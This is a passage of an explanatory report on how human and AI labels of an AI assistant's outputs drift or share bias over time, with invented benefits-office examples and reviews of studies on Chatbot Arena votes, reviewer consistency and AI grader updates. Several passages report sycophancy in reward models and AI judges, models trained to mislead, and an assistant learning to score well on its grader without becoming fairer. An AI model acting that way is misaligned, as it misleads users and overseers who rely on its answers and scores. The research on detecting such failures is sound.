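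But people may disagree about what is irrelevant. Sang and Stanton describe research by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with little anti-Black prejudice considered hate speech less protected by free speech when the target was Black than when the target was white. A test that only checked for equal treatment would flag these people as biased. They could reply that the same words do more harm to a group with a history of persecution. A developer deciding whether to correct their labels has to take a position on that argument, and collecting more labels won't settle it.

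### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts labels they held back from training. Those labels come from the same reviewers, so a model that has learned their shared bias will score well. The check isn't very sensitive to random errors either. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

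Many developers also mix test items with known answers into the work. For these items, Hosking and colleagues used answers to the wrong request, and reviewers rated them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. These reviewers were largely attentive, but others recruited in the same way later missed factual errors in confident prose. To measure that weakness, the office would need test letters that are fluent, confident and wrong about a rule. Such letters can reveal factual mistakes that reviewers share, but they can't test fairness judgements that have no agreed answer.

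Expert checks help most when the experts also get time and evidence. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. Many of the readers they recruited were teachers, writers or editors, yet they accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers when they had three minutes to decide. If the office asks its lawyers to check labels, it should give them the claimant's file and enough time to read it.

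An AI system can help reviewers by writing critiques that point out possible errors. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on AI help for reviewers has not tested it on such errors. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary training.

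AI judges also introduce their own errors. In *FIGS* (2026), two models graded whether an assistant had given in when a user challenged its answers. Reading the same answers, one model flagged 93 of 400 cases and the other flagged 40. Wu told AI judges which answer they had chosen and then pressed them to change that choice. The median judge gave in 91.4% of the time, so an AI judge asked for a second opinion should not see the reviewer's verdict first.

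The judges' criteria also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause this problem. When they picked values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

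Developers can also try to correct the reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that the reward model scored. They told a model to defend each misconception, had it write 4,096 answers, and used the reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added request picked a false answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets of answers contained no truthful one. Adding the request helped, but left most of that gap.

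Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. They derive the correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained system as little as possible. Their measure counts only agreement with false beliefs, so a developer has to know which beliefs are false. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the system had before this stage of training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 already had some when its reinforcement learning began.

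## Why would the same output get a different label later?

Reviewers' standards can also change over time. When they do, the benefits office can't reliably compare one month's score with the next, as it could if the reviewers shared an error that stayed constant. Suppose six of the ten reviewers accept the refusal over the missing payslip in March, but only three of the same ten accept it in September. The letter is the same, so the change must come from the reviewers, their instructions or their working conditions.

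Few studies of label drift have used ethical labels on AI logs. The largest study concerns the general quality of chatbot answers, and others used research proposals, kidney patients, blood cells or ancient myths. The same mechanisms may well affect the office's reviewers, but the effects may differ in size.

### Rising expectations

People who get used to better assistants may stop accepting answers that once satisfied them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A vote for one answer is a comparison, while "both are bad" works like an absolute label because the voter judges that neither answer was good enough.

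The researchers write q₁ and q₂ for the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r for the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

If voters reject the same two models more often, r may have risen, or voters may be noticing more flaws, which lowers q. The answers may also have become worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder requests.

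To rule out changes in the models, the researchers kept only pairs of fixed versions, which were either dated releases that companies offer as unchanging or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and it rose in every pair.

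People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Over those seven months, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the margin of error allows for a change of about 2 points in the stronger model's share. That share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by up to 9 points in the early months, while the site had few votes on a small set of models, and only partly recovered.

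A change in who votes could explain such a trend even if no individual became stricter, so Chen and colleagues also followed individual voters. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. People's first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived, so newcomers probably started with a higher standard.

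This fits adaptation-level theory, the psychologist Harry Helson's idea that people judge a thing against a reference built from similar things they have experienced. That reference seems to move slowly, since voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote.

Other explanations account for at most part of the rise. The trend was 1.57 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, subject, difficulty and length of requests, and 1.30 for easy requests in English. A company can also change a fixed model's settings, which would often change the length of its answers. Among dated releases whose answers stayed about the same length, the trend was 0.97 points a month, the lowest of the researchers' estimates but still more than half the original figure.

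The models on the site improved while voters became stricter, and the two changes almost cancelled out. An average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A developer who looked only at this share would have missed the improvement.

The drift was also largely the same for all models, so the researchers could remove most of it. For each of eighteen frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted those changes from the votes on its own pairs. Before the correction, seventeen of the models appeared to be getting worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still had a significant upward trend and one a downward trend. This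 is good evidence that relabelling a fixed set of old outputs can reveal labelling drift. Arena's models were fixed but still answered new requests, so relabelling fixed answers would be a stricter check.

The study has important limits. The voters are a self-selected public judging general quality, and the log identifies them by network address, so two people who share a connection may count as one. The log contains no text from requests or answers, so nobody can check whether people asked equally hard things. The researchers could not tell whether voters had raised their threshold or were examining answers more closely. They also could not show that better models caused the change, because model quality was almost perfectly correlated with the date.

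If the office's reviewers drifted at Arena's rate, that would explain less than a third of the fall from 90% to 84% between March and April. They might also drift the other way. Chen and colleagues cite work by Filippas and colleagues on an online labour market, where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

### When bad outputs become rare

Developers retrain a system to make bad outputs rarer, and when they succeed, reviewers may judge the remaining outputs differently. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a similar shift, first with colours. Students looked at 1,000 dots and said whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200, students began to call some purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would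 become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

In their seventh study, Levari and colleagues tested judgments about ethics instead of colour. They asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of a board that reviews research on people, and to approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using ratings from about 360 people online. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

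For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at one third. For the others, it began to fall after 96 proposals and reached about 4% by the 169th. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while the stable group rejected ambiguous proposals as often at the end as at the start.

The researchers used a statistical model of each approval or rejection to test for an interaction, meaning that the link between a proposal's rating and its rejection changed over time in one group and not in the other. The interaction coefficient was 5.10 (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), which is strong evidence of a change but does not translate directly into a number of extra rejections. The study covered only one session at one university, but it is still the closest evidence for the office because the students were making ethical judgements.

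Studies of visual search have found the opposite, that people tend to miss rare targets. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, cite examples from radiology and airport baggage screening. They also reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting magnifies an error that most people make.

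Feedback may explain why making targets rare has opposite effects. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) compared people who were told after each answer whether they were right with people who were not. As targets became rare, people with feedback became less likely to call an ambiguous item a target, and people without it became more likely to. One plausible reason is that people with feedback keep learning that "no" is usually correct, while people without it judge each item against the others they have seen.

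But feedback may not be the only influence. The students who sorted blood cells had feedback only during practice, yet they still missed rare cancerous cells. The researchers had told them the exact share of cancerous cells before each block of images, which may have had an effect similar to feedback. Levari's students knew at most that the share of what they were looking for would fall.

Epping and colleagues tested feedback directly in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw came from a separate set with known answers, which provided the feedback and determined the prizes. The researchers set the share of images showing cancerous cells in this set at 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

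People who received the 20% mix missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones. People labeled the same images in both cases, so the choice of feedback images changed the standard they applied. The error also carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. With the 20% mix and yes-or-no answers, the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

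Fairness reviewers usually get no feedback, because nobody has an answer key, so Levari's result is probably the better guide to their behavior. But if the office mixes in test letters with known answers and tells reviewers how they did, the proportion of unfair test letters could make them more or less likely to call a letter unfair.

Suppose the office reviews 500 letters, of which 100 are clearly unfair and 100 are borderline. Reviewers reject all the clearly unfair ones and 30 of the borderline ones, or 26% in total. Retraining then cuts the clearly unfair letters to 20 and leaves 100 borderline. These invented figures show what the office might measure next:

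| How reviewers respond | Clearly unfair letters rejected | Borderline letters rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep the same standard | 20 of 20 | 30 of 100 | 10% |
| They widen their idea of unfairness | 20 of 20 | 60 of 100 | 16% |
| They become reluctant to reject | 12 of 20 | 15 of 100 | 5% |

If reviewers start counting more kinds of letters as unfair, the office will underestimate its progress, and further retraining will make the system less likely to write letters that reviewers used to accept. If reviewers become reluctant to reject letters, the score will look excellent even though they have approved eight clearly unfair letters, which will then be used as training examples.

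Rarity might also explain part of the Arena trend, because bad answers became less common as models improved, and voters got no feedback. But if the effect depends on what people saw on Arena, it can't explain the whole trend, because newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote.

How often reviewers see bad letters can affect how readily they label a letter bad, and the office can control that mix. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied how often the phrase "rather than" annoys readers of scientific papers. Almost all the annoying uses came from recent papers. Partly because the mix can affect labeling, the team kept some older sentences in a batch made up mainly of recent ones.

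### Learning the criteria by grading

Reviewers may not know exactly what they are looking for until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting changes in their criteria "criteria drift". Its participants were nine industry practitioners who graded a language model's outputs while using a tool that builds automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were.

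In a qualitative study of nine people, participants added new criteria when they came across a kind of failure they had not anticipated. They also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing. A study of this kind and size can't show how common these changes are, and the participants were not labelling for ethics.

A reviewer may add a criterion after reading more outputs. At the benefits office, she might pass twenty letters that give the appeal deadline but not the address for appeals. Then she reads one that includes the address, realises how useful it is, and starts rejecting letters without it. She would now reject the first twenty too.

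She could become more lenient by reinterpreting the instructions. Suppose they require every refusal to give a reason. At first she expects the letter to name the missing document. After reading hundreds of letters that say only "your evidence was insufficient", she may begin to count that phrase as a reason. The written instructions haven't changed, so the office won't notice the change in her labels by checking them.

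### The same reviewer on another day

Some labels change without following any trend, because people are often unsure and can answer the same question differently on different days. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Since they were choosing between two options, asking reviewers to compare outputs doesn't guarantee consistent labels either.

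Zamaraeva and colleagues used hidden repeats to measure how consistently people label single items. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early sentences reappeared later, unmarked. One researcher gave the repeats the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. The two agreed with each other on 73.6% of sentences, so some apparent disagreement between reviewers may come from each reviewer's own inconsistency. They were much more consistent with themselves than with each other about which sentences were annoying.

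One of the two researchers reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. In random samples from 2026 papers, this researcher found 11.5% of uses annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The other researcher's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The sets contained different sentences, and the fall could easily be chance. But if two reviewers do drift in opposite directions, their average can stay the same while both change.

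Consistency can be much lower over longer gaps and with more complicated categories. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The kappa between attempts was 0.47–0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17–0.29 for their functions.

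The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the result. But this was only one person using category names without definitions, and reviewers with two options and written rules would probably be more consistent. Still, the result suggests that someone can notice the same thing each time and classify it differently. For example, a reviewer might always spot the false thirty-day wait but label it dishonest in March and merely unhelpful in September.

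Labels can also change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine people who had labelled simple photographs and passed the attention checks, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. They selected these nine because of the drop, so the result shows that accuracy can fall within a session but not how often it does. They also cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of mammograms without cancer in the early morning, but 71.70% in the late morning.

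Mou and colleagues propose a system that sends fewer cases to an expert whose recent answers have been poor. They tested it with simulated experts, and it needs to learn which answers were right, which the office often can't determine when the question is whether a letter was fair. The office can at least shuffle the letters, because if reviewers always reach complicated claims at the end of the morning, the effects of tiredness may look like unfair treatment of those claimants.

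Random inconsistency alone shouldn't raise or lower the monthly score. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed probability p of rejecting a letter each time she sees it. The chance that she accepts it first and rejects it later is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of the reverse is p × (1 − p), which is the same. If many more labels change from acceptable to unacceptable than the reverse, random inconsistency probably isn't the only cause.

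### New instructions and new staff

The office can also change its labels deliberately. If its lawyers decide that nobody should receive a refusal without a telephone call first, the office will label letters sent without a call unacceptable, including those it previously labeled acceptable.

Smaller edits can also change the labels, such as Balagopalan and colleagues' switch from asking whether an item breached a rule to asking about its features. An example in the instructions may also draw attention to one kind of fault. Zamaraeva and colleagues showed their annotators a single example of an annoying sentence, which dismissed an option nobody would choose, and they acknowledge that it may have made the annotators look for that fault.

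Changes to a form's layout may matter less. Chen and colleagues examined eleven major updates to Arena's voting page. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, about the same as on dates when nothing major had changed. They used the dates when the site's code changed, but visitors may have seen the updates on different dates.

The score can change when staff change, even if no reviewer changes her mind. Suppose eight of ten reviewers each reject 10% of letters and the other two each reject 30%, for a team average of 14%. If two strict reviewers replace two lenient ones, the average rises to 18%. Chen and colleagues cite research by Li and Hitt that found a similar effect in product reviews, where early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones.

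Labelers may also become stricter with experience. Among Arena votes cast in the same calendar month, those from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. These people may have been stricter to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that practice made them stricter.

### Which labels change most

A general rise in strictness affects every letter, but it is most visible in borderline cases. Suppose reviewers' standards rise enough to add 0.5 to the log-odds of rejection for every letter. The table shows the result, along with how often a reviewer whose standard has not changed would give the same letter two different labels:

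| Chance of rejection before | Chance after the rise in strictness | Chance of two different labels with no change in standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 29% | 32% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 87% | 32% |
| 95% | 97% | 10% |

Rising expectations could produce the pattern in the middle column. Rarity could too, since Levari's students changed their verdicts mainly on ambiguous proposals. A new staff member makes the most difference to letters that reviewers already disagree about.

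Drift affects retraining only when it changes log-odds unevenly, and the Arena figures allow a rough check of how even the change was. Chen and colleagues divided the pairs into three groups by the strength of the models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.63 percentage points a month for the weakest third, from an average of 20.4%, and by 1.75 points for the strongest third, from an average of 14.5%. In log-odds, that is about 0.10 and 0.14 a month. The drift was fairly even, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it was larger for stronger models.

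New rules and newly discovered criteria affect letters much less evenly, and they can reverse the verdict on a letter that almost everyone used to accept. Under the telephone rule, nine in ten reviewers might now reject a refusal sent without a call, when nine in ten used to accept it. The log-odds of acceptance would fall from 2.20 to −2.20, while a letter granting a claim would keep its old score. Retraining would then steer the assistant away from refusals without a call, as the office's lawyers intended. The assistant would learn the rule in the same way if reviewers had begun to apply it informally, even though nobody at the office had approved it.

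## How can a change in the system be told from a change in the labelling?

The benefits office's monthly score can move because the assistant, the requests or the reviewers changed, and the score alone can't show which. The office can separate these causes if it keeps old outputs and has its current reviewers label some of them again.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers "flag" an output when they label it unacceptable. The office sorts requests into routine ones, such as a change of address, and sensitive ones, such as a claim after a bereavement. In month 6, it also hides 500 randomly chosen month-1 outputs among the reviewers' current work. All the figures are invented:

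| | Routine / sensitive requests | Routine flagged | Sensitive flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 90% / 10% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Month-1 outputs, relabelled in month 6 | 90% / 10% | 14.5% | 39.5% | 17% |
| Month 6 | 80% / 20% | 11% | 26% | 14% |

The published score worsened from 12% to 14%. But reviewers now flag 17% of the old outputs, which haven't changed, so stricter labelling added 5 points.

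To compare the old assistant with the new one, the office has to hold the reviewers and the request mix constant. At the old mix, the month-6 assistant would score 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 26% = 12.5%. The same reviewers gave the old assistant 17%, so the change in the assistant removed 4.5 points. The larger share of sensitive requests then raised the score from 12.5% to 14%, adding 1.5 points:

12% + 5 − 4.5 + 1.5 = 14%

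The score got worse even though the assistant got better.

The size of each part depends on the order in which the office makes the changes. The old assistant, judged by the new reviewers at the new mix, would score 0.8 × 14.5% + 0.2 × 39.5% = 19.5%, which allows two other calculations:

| Order of steps | Labelling | System | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, system, mix | +5 | −4.5 | +1.5 |
| Labelling, mix, system | +5 | −5.5 | +2.5 |
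| Mix, labelling, system | +5.5 | −5.5 | +2 |

A shift towards sensitive requests raises the overall flag rate more when the gap between the flag rates for sensitive and routine requests is larger. That gap was 20 points in month 1. Stricter reviewers widened it to 25, and the new assistant narrowed it to 15. The effect attributed to the shift therefore depends on the order in which the office accounts for the three changes. No order is the correct one, so the office should say which it used.

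The other three possible orders all require knowing how month-1 reviewers would have labelled month-6 outputs, which the office can only estimate. In the example, reviewers' strictness rose by the same amount on the log-odds scale for both types of request. If the same rise applies to the new assistant's outputs, month-1 reviewers would have flagged about 8.6% of them at the old mix of requests, and the improvement would be 3.4 points.

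These figures also contain sampling error. With 500 outputs, a share of 17% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. The office can measure the change in labelling more precisely than this suggests, because reviewers labelled the same outputs twice and only the labels that changed matter. Suppose 40 outputs went from acceptable to flagged and 15 went the other way, a net rise of 25, or 5 points. The standard error is

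√(40 + 15 − 25²/500) / 500 = 1.5 percentage points

so stricter labelling added somewhere between 2 and 8 points. The assistant's improvement is less certain, because that calculation compares different outputs. With 500 outputs from each month, the range runs from about 0.2 to 8.8 points. The office can be fairly confident that the assistant didn't get worse, but it can't say much about how far it improved. Even the 2-point rise in the published score has a margin of about 4 points, so it could have been chance.

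None of these ranges accounts for the choice of reviewers. If two of the ten caused most of the change, a different team might have produced a different result.

### Building a frozen reference set

The relabelled outputs form a fixed reference set. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea in their Arena study, where using fixed pairs of models reduced an apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

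The office should choose the set at the start and store each output with everything the first reviewers saw, including the claimant's file as it stood that day. It should spread the old outputs across reviewers and times of day, because a batch that everyone labels on a Friday afternoon could reflect tiredness. If any current reviewer may receive an old output, the set measures change in the whole team, including changes of staff. To find out whether individual reviewers now label differently, the office has to return some outputs to the people who labelled them before.

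The choice of outputs for the set also matters. Suppose the office picks 250 flagged and 250 accepted outputs from month 1, so as to have plenty of flagged examples. Reviewers' standards haven't changed, but they are inconsistent about borderline cases, so they now accept 40% of the outputs they once flagged and flag 5.5% of those they once accepted. Across all month-1 outputs, 12% of which were flagged, these reversals cancel out, since 0.12 × 40% and 0.88 × 5.5% are both about 4.8%. In the selected set, however, reviewers would flag only 150 + 14 = 164 outputs. The share flagged would fall from 50% to 33%, and the office would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become much more lenient.

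Testing organisations face this problem when they have examiners rescore old answers, a practice called trend scoring. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn that the usual analysis can give seriously biased estimates because it ignores how the testers chose which answers to rescore. Only an analysis that accounted for this selection worked. The office can account for it by calculating changes separately for the outputs it had flagged and those it had accepted, then weighting the results by each group's share in month 1.

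A reviewer who recognises the refusal over the missing payslip may repeat her old label, which would hide a change in her standard. An old benefit rate or a discontinued phrase can reveal that a letter is old, and she may then judge it by what she thinks people expected at the time. The office can test for this by asking reviewers afterwards to guess which letters were old. Removing every clue may be impossible, because if the law has changed, reviewers need to be told which rules applied when the assistant wrote the letter, which reveals its age.

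Old outputs also stop resembling current ones. If the month-1 assistant never offered to telephone claimants, relabelling its letters won't show whether reviewers have changed how they judge such offers. The office can replace part of the set every few months and have reviewers label both the new outputs and the ones they replace in the same month. Errors accumulate over the resulting chain of comparisons. If each of six links has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the whole chain is 1.5 × √6, or about 3.7 points.

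### Overlap, weighting and comparison

When staff leave, the office can have the old and new reviewers label the same letters for a month. The difference between the shares of letters they flag shows how far the change of staff will move the score. This works only if they label separately, because a newcomer who asks her predecessor what to do will appear to share the predecessor's standard. The overlap also can't reveal a change that affects everyone, because old and new reviewers who have all become stricter since month 1 may still agree.

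Weighting by request type removes the effect of a changing mix, as in the worked example, and requires only sorting the requests. But it assumes that a sensitive request in month 6 is about as difficult as one in month 1. If a new rent law brings in harder claims, the extra flags will be wrongly attributed to a change in the assistant. Narrower categories can help, but each contains fewer letters. With 20 types and 500 letters, the average type contains 25 letters, and a flagged rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A type of request that didn't exist in month 1 also has no month 1 share to use as a weight.

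The office could also show reviewers the current answer beside the month-1 assistant's answer to the same request, in random order, and ask which is fairer. On Arena, such choices were much steadier than absolute verdicts.

Comparing new answers with a fixed old one becomes less informative as the assistant improves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reviewers choose the new answer 95% of the time when its reward is 3 higher than the old one's, and only 98% of the time when it is 4 higher. An answer can also win without being acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for both a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability, which would let the office track both the relative and absolute standards.

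### Replaying old requests on a new version

Another option is to send the month-1 requests to the month-6 assistant and have reviewers label the old and new answers together without knowing which is which. The requests and the reviewers are then the same for both versions, so any difference in the labels comes from the assistant or from chance.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, used this approach to compare the March and June versions of two models behind ChatGPT. These models are long out of date, but the dispute over the results still matters for anyone who replays fixed requests. The revised paper reports these figures for GPT-4:

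| Result on the same questions | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once researchers removed non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The first version of the paper included the fall from 52% to 10% but not the corrected figures below it. Many readers took it as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had penalised the June model for adding text around its code without checking whether the code was right. The added text was mostly a pair of formatting marks. Once the researchers removed such text, the June model did better than the March one. The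 drop in usable output was real for anyone who fed the answers straight into another program, since GPT-4 had ignored an instruction to return only code, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the original arithmetic test contained only prime numbers. They added 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised paper tested equal numbers of primes and composites. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored close to 50%, but the March version still scored 84.0%. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled from all composites in their range, most of which have a small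 factor that is easy to spot.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does when asked in a particular way. Retraining can change behaviour while leaving capability intact. They also note that a user whose usual request stops working may suffer much the same whether the model has lost the capability or only changed its behaviour. The benefits office should therefore replay requests in claimants' original wording and read the changed answers before deciding what the difference means.

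Assistants can also answer the same request differently each time. The researchers checked this for GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such a rerun a null test, and criticises earlier work for not stating how small a change it could detect. It also reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can assign that name to an updated model, so an office that records only the name may not know which version it tested.

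A replay is least realistic in long conversations, because a claimant's second message depends on the assistant's first answer. It can also make the new version look better than it is if the office has trained that version on the replayed requests.

### Harsh and lenient examiners

When essay marks fall, schools and examination boards have long had to work out whether the essays are weaker or the examiners harsher. They can link one year to another by reusing some questions, so that students in both years face questions of equal difficulty, but examiners may still mark the answers differently. Boards can measure this difference by having current examiners rescore old answers to those questions.

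Drift can be small when examiners work within such a system. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a study that followed examiners across several rounds of a large testing programme. Examiners marked mathematics fairly consistently over time. They became slightly stricter on short answers in English, and on essays they became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The combined effect on students' final scores was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

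This comes from a scoring company's own summary, and larger changes in opposite directions can cancel out to leave a small net effect. Still, it suggests the steady rise on Arena isn't inevitable. Arena's voters had no training, no marking guide and no examples to keep them consistent.

Testing researchers often separate examiners from students with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. "Facet" means anything that affects the score, such as the student, the question or the examiner. For an acceptable-or-unacceptable label, a simple version is

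ln(P(accept) / P(reject)) = quality of the letter − severity of the reviewer

If reviewers answer several questions about each letter, the model subtracts a difficulty for each question. For a scale such as 1 to 5, it also includes a threshold for each step up. The model can also include a separate severity for each reviewer in each month.

In the worked example, the model describes the whole change in labelling with one number, a rise of 0.42 in severity.

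A formula that predicts labels from letter quality and reviewer severity can't separate a change in one from a change in the other unless something links the months. If every month-6 letter were one unit better and every month-6 reviewer one unit more severe, the formula would predict the same labels. A set of old letters that reviewers label in both months provides the link, because the quality of those letters is fixed. A shared reviewer isn't enough when her standard may have changed.

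The simple model also assumes that a reviewer who becomes stricter does so equally for every letter. An informal rule against refusals without a telephone call breaks this assumption because it makes reviewers stricter only about refusals. If the office reports only average severity, it will understate the change for refusals and show a change for other letters that did not happen. Checking the old letters by type would reveal the difference.

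### AI graders as a fixed yardstick

An AI grader doesn't get tired or become stricter after months of reading better letters. If the office keeps the same model, instructions and settings, the grader can score month-6 outputs by nearly the same standard it applied in month 1, which human reviewers can't do.

A fixed grader also keeps its errors, so if it accepts the false thirty-day wait in month 1, it will probably accept it in month 6. Sunkavalli (2026) found in *LLM Judges as Raters* that averaging repeated scores from the same grader makes them more stable but not more accurate. A grader that the office also uses in retraining is an especially poor measure, since the assistant may have learned to score well on it without becoming fairer.

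Keeping a grader fixed can be difficult when another company runs it. Sunkavalli tested 12 language models as graders on 977 Brazilian exam essays and 1,400 essays in English. Partway through, the provider restricted one model, which stopped responding before it had graded the English essays. The office can avoid this by running a model whose weights it has saved, though a newer hosted model may grade better.

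Sunkavalli then treated the AI graders like human examiners and fitted the many-facet Rasch model. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on average, but their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a grader puts the essays in a similar order. A grader could take 200 points off every essay without changing that order, but doing so could lower the pass rate that an office publishes.

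Sunkavalli tested five updates from one model to its successor, and each also changed severity, by up to 133 points. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of two AI models, Claude Opus and Gemini, decide whether to accept the same academic papers. The share accepted fell by 52 points for Claude Opus, on 183 papers, and by 53 points for Gemini, on 60. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance, and rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. Arena's voters became about 18 points more likely to reject both answers over fifteen months. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an automatic update to an office's AI grader could cause more drift in a day than its human reviewers would in a year.

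Newer graders aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that an update can make scores higher or lower, change what the grader rewards, or reduce its ability to tell outputs apart. The office should therefore run both versions on the reference set before it switches:

- If every score has moved by about the same amount, the office can subtract the difference.
- If outputs have changed places in the ranking, no single correction will restore the old scores, and the office has to rescore its old outputs with the new grader.
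- If the new grader can no longer tell good outputs from bad, the office shouldn't use its scores.

In Sunkavalli's data, calibration against human-scored essays reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1, although disagreements about particular essays remained. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five updates, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. The benefits office would probably need more items, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

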